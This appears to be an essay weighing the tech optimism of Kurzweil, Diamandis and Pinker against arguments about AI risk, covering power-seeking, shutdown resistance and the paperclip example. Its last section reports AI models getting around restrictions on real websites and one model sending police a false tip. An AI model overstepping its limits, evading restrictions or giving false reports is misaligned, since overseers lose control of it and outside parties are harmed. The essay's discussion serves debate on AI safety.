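If Keary is right that innovation is uneven, nobody can safely extend a past trend. Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then faster, then levelling off. But as engineers approach the limits of one technology, they have more reason to look for another. When they could not make vacuum tubes any smaller, they turned to transistors. Kurzweil counts five successive technologies in twentieth-century computing, and together their progress forms a fairly smooth exponential curve.

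This resembles Simon's theory of shortages and has the same weakness. A strong incentive makes people search, but it does not guarantee they will find anything in time. Kurzweil concedes that transport has levelled off, and says that phone calls and virtual meetings now meet many of the needs that once required travel. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the number of airline passengers more than doubled between 2001 and 2019 while airliners got no faster. Software also improved more slowly than hardware. Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, compared with every year for the price-performance of processors.

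Progress in AI shows that sustained growth in computing can produce abilities that most experts thought were far away, but not that Kurzweil fully understood why. He expected the main ideas to come from copying the brain, although he allowed for other routes, whereas the language models that brought the breakthrough learned mostly from huge amounts of human writing. Success in AI also does not show that medicine or manufacturing will follow the same curve.

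### From cheap computing to abundance

Christine Lagarde, then head of the International Monetary Fund, once objected to Kurzweil that people cannot eat, wear or live in information technology. He replied that food, clothes and buildings would become information technologies too. He predicted that people would be able to print clothes from free designs by the early 2020s, but printing clothes at home has not become common.

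In *Abundance* (2012), Diamandis and Kotler similarly extend their argument from computing to physical goods. They begin with aluminium, which was once more precious than gold because it was hard to extract from its ore. Then chemists learned to extract it with electricity, and it became cheap. Diamandis and Kotler argue that many other shortages are like this. The Earth receives far more solar energy than people use and has oceans full of water, but people lack a cheap way to collect the energy and remove the salt.

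Diamandis and Kotler expect better solar panels to provide energy and new purifiers, such as the inventor Dean Kamen's Slingshot, to provide clean water. They think genetically modified crops, indoor farms and meat grown from cells will help feed everyone. They also expect free online lessons and AI tutors to spread education, and cheap sensors and AI diagnosis to improve health care. They predict that within a generation everyone will have access to goods and services once reserved for a wealthy few.

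Their forecast that about three billion more people would be online by 2020 was nearly right. According to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that tracks Internet use, the number of users rose from about 2 billion in 2010 to about 4.7 billion in 2020, and reached 6 billion in 2025. Solar power has also become much cheaper.

Progress against hunger has been disappointing. The UN's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World* (2025) estimates that about 673 million people went hungry in 2024, more than in 2015. The world already grows enough to feed them, but war, poverty and high prices keep them from getting it. Cheaper technology can help with some of these problems, but it cannot end wars.

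### Joy's case for giving up dangerous technologies

Kurzweil's forecasts alarmed Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who had read part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before it was published. Joy replied in *Wired* with *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, so one mistake or attack could spread out of control. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large facilities, but a small group might need only knowledge to misuse these technologies. Joy therefore called for relinquishment, which means choosing not to develop a technology because it is too dangerous, and he was willing to limit the search for some kinds of knowledge.

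Kurzweil agrees that the dangers are real. In *The Singularity Is Near* he warns that terrorists could design a virus that spreads easily, stays hidden for a long time and kills nearly everyone it infects. But he rejects broad bans because they would delay cures for disease and ways to reduce poverty. He also argues that they would be almost impossible to enforce, because nanotechnology, for example, grows out of many separate efforts to make things smaller. Only a worldwide totalitarian government could enforce such a ban, and even then some people would continue in secret. Responsible scientists would obey it and lose the tools they need to build defences.

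Kurzweil prefers narrow limits, such as an agreement not to build tiny machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He also accepts that temporary bans may sometimes be necessary. In the 1970s, biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments for ten months while they worked out safety rules. Above all, he wants governments to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on defences, especially against engineered viruses.

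His model for defence is the fight against computer viruses, which programmers have mostly kept under control by responding to each new threat. The comparison is not very reassuring, because programmers learned to do this largely by trial and error, which Kurzweil himself says people cannot rely on when a mistake might destroy civilisation. His point about secret work is also stronger for biology than for today's most advanced AI, because a small laboratory is easier to hide than the enormous data centres where developers train the largest models.

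### Would merging with AI keep people safe?

Kurzweil expects each new technology to help control the one before it, with tiny robots defeating engineered viruses and AI defeating dangerous tiny robots. But he offers no later technology to protect people from a hostile superintelligence. He says no purely technical strategy will work, because a greater intelligence will always find a way round safeguards designed by a lesser one. In an imaginary conversation in the book, he says that AI will help people stay ahead of destructive nanotechnology, and he agrees when another character says this assumes the AI is "on our side".

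He remains optimistic because he expects people to put AI in their bodies and brains, where it "will reflect our values because it will be us". He also expects many groups to develop AI in small steps in an open market, where people can reject products they do not like. He therefore advises promoting liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society now. He admits that this is vague and "certainly not foolproof".

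Timing is a serious problem for this plan. By Kurzweil's dates, machines will match human intelligence about 16 years before the Singularity. His AI forecast is roughly on schedule, but the tiny robots he expected to connect brains to computers are not. People may therefore have to live for a long time with very capable AIs that are not part of any person.

Even a successful merger might not preserve human values. Kurzweil predicts that by the end of this century the artificial part of human intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than the biological part. It is hard to see why such a small part would remain in charge. The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) that enough changes to a person's brain may leave somebody else in their place, so people who enhance themselves could end their own lives without knowing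 it.

Spreading power widely might keep any one AI in check, as Ridley hopes, but it would also give more people the means to design a deadly virus, one of Kurzweil's main fears. Kurzweil does not say how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, so it is unclear whether his optimism would pass Königs's test, in which a one-in-five chance of extinction outweighs a probable benefit.

### Kurzweil's later views

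Kurzweil's position changed little over the next decade. In the interview *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders, and artificial intelligence ethics* (Thompson, 2017), he called intelligence "inherently uncontrollable" but opposed both banning AI and slowing it down. He cited biotechnology as a model, saying that its abuse had so far harmed nobody, by accident or on purpose. That record ended soon afterward if Ridley is right that Covid probably began with a laboratory leak.

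In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Kurzweil did not sign it, and warned that those who paused might fall behind those who did not. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he gave more attention to technical research on misaligned AI. One method he discusses is having AIs argue against each other so that humans can judge their answers. Such research gives researchers more to do than his earlier advice about promoting good values, but he still expects people to merge with AI.

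He repeated that view in November 2026, telling Fortune that AI "did not come from Mars" and is a way for humans to expand who they are. AI's human origin is not much comfort, since humans also made nuclear weapons.

### Diamandis on the risks

Diamandis and Kotler discuss Joy's fears in an appendix to *Abundance* called "Dangers of the Exponentials". They cover bioterrorism, cybercrime and the loss of jobs to robots and AI, and, like Kurzweil, they doubt that bans can stop dangerous technologies. They treat AI mainly as a threat to employment and do not seriously consider whether it might pursue goals of its own, which is a large gap in a book that relies on AI to teach children and diagnose disease.

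Diamandis called the Singularity "the most important transition in human history" in 2026, the year he and Kotler published *We Are As Gods*. He treated the arrival of superintelligence as certain, and asked his readers whether they were building companies to take advantage of it and thinking about what it would mean for their investments and children. Those questions are sensible if superintelligence does what people want, but Kurzweil says nobody can guarantee that it will.

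## Steven Pinker: measured progress and doubts about AI catastrophe

Pinker bases his optimism on records of how people have lived, while Kurzweil and Diamandis base theirs on forecasts. He also doubts that the superintelligence Kurzweil expects is a coherent idea. In most of *Enlightenment Now*, he argues that life has improved enormously over about 250 years. In one chapter, "Existential Threats", he argues that people have little reason to fear that AI will destroy them.

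### The evidence for progress

Pinker credits progress to three ideals he associates with the Enlightenment. Reason means demanding good grounds for beliefs, science means testing ideas against the world, and humanism means judging actions by their effect on human well-being. People who hold these ideals look for solutions to problems, keep the ones that work and build on them.

The table shows four of his measures alongside newer figures from the UN, the World Bank, UNESCO and V-Dem, a Swedish institute that tracks democracy.

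| Worldwide measure | Early figure | *Enlightenment Now* | Newer figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 29 years (mid-18th century) | 71 years (2015) | 73 years (UN, 2024) |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | About 90% (1820) | About 10% (2015) | About 10% (World Bank, 2025) |
| Adult literacy | 12% (early 19th century) | 83% | About 88% (UNESCO, 2024) |
| Share of people living in democracies | 1% (early 19th century) | About two-thirds | 28% (V-Dem, 2024) |

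The poverty figure looks flat partly because the World Bank raised its poverty line in 2025. The fall in democracy also partly reflects a change in definition, since V-Dem applies stricter tests than Pinker's source and no longer counts India as a democracy. But by V-Dem's count, the share of people living under autocracy is the highest since 1978. Pinker had listed a record number of democracies among the good news of 2018. According to *How the world left Steven Pinker behind* (McRedmond, 2025), Pinker is still careful to stress that the world is not sliding back into the dark ages.

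These figures show that life improved, but they don't show that Enlightenment ideals were the cause. Average life expectancy hardly rose before about 1870, a century after the Enlightenment's best-known thinkers were writing. Pinker's best evidence for the power of ideas comes from the history of slavery. In *Enlightenment Wars*, an essay he wrote a year after the book, he responds to critics who blame the Enlightenment for slavery. He argues that societies had kept slaves for thousands of years, and that nobody before the Enlightenment seriously proposed freeing all of them. The effect of ideals on poverty is much harder to separate from the effects of trade, coal and trade unions.

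### Why Pinker uses many measures

Some critics accused Pinker of picking the figures that suited him. He replied that he began with health, wealth and education, which everyone accepts as basic measures of well-being, and then added others such as violence, oppression and happiness. He used public data, covered the whole world where he could and included every available year. He said that moving the poverty line shifts the curve up or down but cannot turn a steep fall into a rise.

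Using many measures produces the "pluralistic overwhelm" that Danaher described, since a critic who distrusts the poverty figures still has to account for longer lives and wider literacy. The measures are not independent, though, because a country that grows richer can usually afford more clinics and schools. Fifteen improving measures may therefore have one cause, so they provide less evidence about *why* life improved than fifteen independent measures would.

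Pinker was more selective about the environment, which he accepts has got worse over the past 250 years. He plotted one alarming trend, carbon dioxide emissions, and four encouraging ones, such as fewer oil spills and more protected land. He concedes he perhaps should have included falling biodiversity and freshwater supplies, but says he wanted to counter the fatalism of environmental journalism.

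### From past gains to future safety

Pinker does not think progress is guaranteed. He writes that the outcome "depends entirely on what we do now". In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from the chapter on existential threats, he says nobody can promise that a cataclysm will never happen.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson agrees with nearly all of Pinker's facts but does not share his optimism. In *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now* (2018), he imagines a book published in 1923 about how much life had improved for Europe's Jews since they gained equal rights. Its author could reasonably have pointed out that an extraordinary number of things would have to go wrong at once to wipe out those gains.

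Extinction is even harder to predict from past experience, because nobody survives to record it. Émile Torres, who then published as Phil Torres, makes this point in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* (2018). If the risk of extinction had been 0.5% a year for the past 80 years, humanity would have had a 67% chance of surviving. Everyone alive today would see a record without extinction, just as they would if the risk had been a hundred times smaller. Even if we ignore that only survivors can look back, this record is only about one and a half times as likely under the smaller risk, so it is weak evidence that the risk was smaller.

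Pinker, in an essay adapted from the same chapter, replies that technology has made this era "a uniquely safe one", because people can now track asteroids and may one day be able to cool supervolcanoes. But natural dangers were already small. He notes that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies a risk of roughly one in 10,000 per century. If technology removed all of that risk but added a larger one, people would be less safe than their ancestors. Pinker himself considers nuclear war a real threat that is nowhere near solved.

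### Do warnings do more harm than good?

Pinker thinks constant talk of doom is dangerous in itself. False alarms can lead to disasters, as when fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons helped justify the 2003 invasion. People can also only worry about so much, and exotic threats may distract them from climate change and nuclear war. Worst of all, people who think humanity is finished may stop trying to save it.

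He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries for this last claim. Most of those who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that people should concentrate on looking after themselves and their loved ones. But Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley, who ran the survey, found that about three-quarters of all respondents wanted people to transform their way of life to create a better future. Torres adds that fear can motivate people, and that it led Torres to study these risks.

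Pinker compares fear of AI to the panic over the Y2K bug, a fault that many people expected to crash computers on 1 January 2000. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs and very little went wrong, even in countries that had done little to prepare. Torres checked the *New York Times* article that Pinker cites and found that it called much of the alarm overblown but some of the concerns legitimate.

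Torres also accuses Pinker of misusing quotations. Pinker quotes the political economist Eric Zencey on the "seduction in apocalyptic thinking". Zencey told Torres that the words were accurate but "taken completely out of context", because he believes an ecological apocalypse is a real danger. Pinker replied in an email, which the biologist Jerry Coyne published on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, in January 2019. He said he had quoted an apt remark about why such fears are attractive and had not claimed that Zencey thought them groundless. That is a fair defence of the quotation, but a reader of the chapter would not guess that Zencey believed the danger was real.

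The main weakness of Pinker's argument is that, as he admits, the effect of a warning has no bearing on whether it is true. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. Price was criticising an editorial in *Nature*, but his rule applies equally to Pinker, who would have to show that an AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and not just far-fetched.

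Pinker thinks that nobody can estimate such small probabilities and that a figure of 0.01 or 0.00001 only reflects the assessor's confidence. But if nobody can tell a risk of one in a hundred from one in a hundred thousand, then nobody, including Pinker, can show that the risk from AI is small enough to ignore.

His better reply is that Price's kind of reasoning could justify spending any amount on any danger that is not logically impossible. In a 2020 debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which the Future of Life Institute published as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations*, he asked whether people should prepare for the evolution of "toxic killer gerbils". Russell replied that they certainly should if somebody were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding them. A risk deserves attention when there is some reason to expect it, and companies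 are trying to build extremely capable AI.

Pinker still holds this view. He summed it up in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) by saying that the dangers of AI are real but "doomerism may be counterproductive". Alexander, a blogger who worries about AI, had challenged him to a public debate, which Pinker declined as too confrontational. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". Pinker returned to the difference between AI safety and AI doom that November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

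### Would an intelligent machine want power?

Pinker argues that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, and it does not determine what the goal is. Humans often want to dominate their rivals because they evolved by natural selection, which is competitive. Engineers design AI, so they need not give it that desire. He compares the fear of a takeover to worrying that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle.

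Most researchers who worry about AI accept that intelligence and goals are separate. They worry that an AI might seek power as a means to some other end. Whatever its goal, it will usually do better if it keeps running, gains more resources and stops people from changing that goal. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says he explained this to an audience in Brussels in 2017, and that Pinker repeated the mistake minutes later on the same panel. *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk* (Häggström, 2019) describes such errors as part of a pattern.

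Pinker did address the argument in his debate with Russell. He said that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it in a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings to defend its colony. The phone is a poor example because it makes no plans that losing power would disrupt. The bee shows that self-preservation can give way to another goal, but an AI willing to sacrifice itself for a task might still resist anyone who tried to switch it off before the task was done.

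### Is general intelligence a confused idea?

Pinker describes intelligence as a collection of gadgets, each suited to particular problems. People are good at bringing up children and computers are good at sorting millions of records, so he sees little sense in asking when AI will exceed "human-level intelligence". In 2018 he called artificial general intelligence, an AI that can handle nearly any intellectual task, "barely coherent". He also said he knew of no projects to build one, although DeepMind's founders had set out to do so in 2010.

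Russell accepts that intelligence has no single scale. Chimpanzees can beat humans at remembering strings of digits, but humans still control the fate of chimpanzees. A machine could therefore be dangerous without being better than people at everything.

In a later exchange, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) gave an example of superintelligence that doesn't require an exact definition. He imagined a computer that simulates Albert Einstein's brain at a thousand times its normal speed. Given what Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. Thousands of these simulations working together would soon far surpass human thinkers.

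Pinker gave three reasons for doubt. Einstein was brilliant at physics but naive about world government. The number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster would help very little. And scientists must wait for experiments, however fast they think. Aaronson answered that the simulated Einstein would already have the real Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts, so the extra speed would matter a great deal.

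Pinker's point about experiments applies well to medicine, where researchers must wait to see whether patients recover. It applies less to mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer at once, and AI has advanced especially fast in both. His claim about gadgets looks much weaker now. In 2022 he wrote that nobody was using the language model GPT-3 to answer email or draft legal briefs, except to show off what it could do. Within a few years, people were using a single model for both tasks, as well as for writing software and proving theorems.

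He also argued that an AI without human help would be "an impotent brain in a vat", because it would need factories to build better chips. Aaronson replies that a mammoth could have reasoned the same way about the first humans, who were clever but small and weak. Intelligence did not give humans spears overnight, but it eventually gave them spears and far more. AI agents can also already act in the world, since people let them browse the web, send email and spend money.

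### The paperclip problem

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it were powerful enough, it would turn everything it could reach into paperclips, including people. It would do this without hating us, because our bodies contain atoms it could use and we might try to switch it off. Bostrom meant this as an illustration of how a harmless-looking goal can go wrong, not as a forecast.

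Pinker calls such stories self-refuting because they assume that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would give it control of the world without testing it, and that an AI clever enough to rearrange matter would misunderstand a simple request. He says intelligence includes working out what a speaker means and balancing conflicting goals. In his 2019 email he added that no complex technology has only one goal, and that even his food processor has a safety guard.

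Pinker has a point about misunderstanding. Current language models are usually good at working out what people mean, and few would take "kill the light" literally. But Aaronson notes that this argument conflicts with Pinker's earlier one. If intelligence and goals are separate, a very intelligent AI could know exactly what its makers wanted and still pursue something they would find insane.

Adding more goals does not solve the problem either, as Russell explained in the 2020 debate. An AI's goals, however many, amount to a ranking of possible futures, and its makers will almost certainly leave out something people value. Nobody would think to include the colour of the sky, for example, but many people would be upset if it turned orange with pink stripes.

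The omission matters because an AI may sacrifice whatever its goals leave out. Suppose it must divide 100 hectares between factories and parks, and its goals cover ten factory products but not parks. If more land always means more output, the best plan by those goals has no parks, however carefully the AI's makers weighed the ten products.

Pinker replied that nobody would give such a system unlimited power. Russell recalled a similar exchange with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, who had said that only extremely stupid people would put a wrong goal into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. Russell asked about Facebook's use of clicks to choose what people saw. LeCun said the company had dropped that years ago because it was the wrong goal.

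### Will engineers test AI before trusting it?

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker relies heavily on engineers' concern for safety. Death rates from accidents at work, at home and on the roads have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He thinks it absurd to suppose that engineers will forget this experience and give untested machines control of the world.

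Those improvements came largely from trial and error, which, as Kurzweil admits, people cannot rely on when one mistake might destroy civilisation. Testing can also miss faults. Russell says Intel tested its Pentium chip with billions of multiplications and still missed an error in its arithmetic. Testing everything a very capable AI might do in the real world would be far harder. People also sometimes build things they know are dangerous, as Aaronson points out about nuclear weapons. AI would be harder to contain than bombs, because anyone who obtained the software could copy it.

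In 2020, however, Russell said it was not particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because people would probably get early warnings and respond to them. Pinker had listed him among the experts who were not worried, and Torres disputed this. Pinker defended including him by noting that Russell had given five reasons for optimism. But those were ways of managing the risk, and Russell thinks they will work only if people take the risk seriously.

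Some early warnings have now arrived. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

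Pinker could fairly cite this as engineers finding and correcting a fault. But the models didn't need a lust for power to get past restrictions, and some of the trouble happened during tests meant to make AI safe. Anthropic was also sometimes slow to notice problems. In July one model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the police later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

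In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. This supports Pinker's view that today's AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but not his explanation. METR's main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough, rather than that Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe, and that reason will weaken as the models improve.
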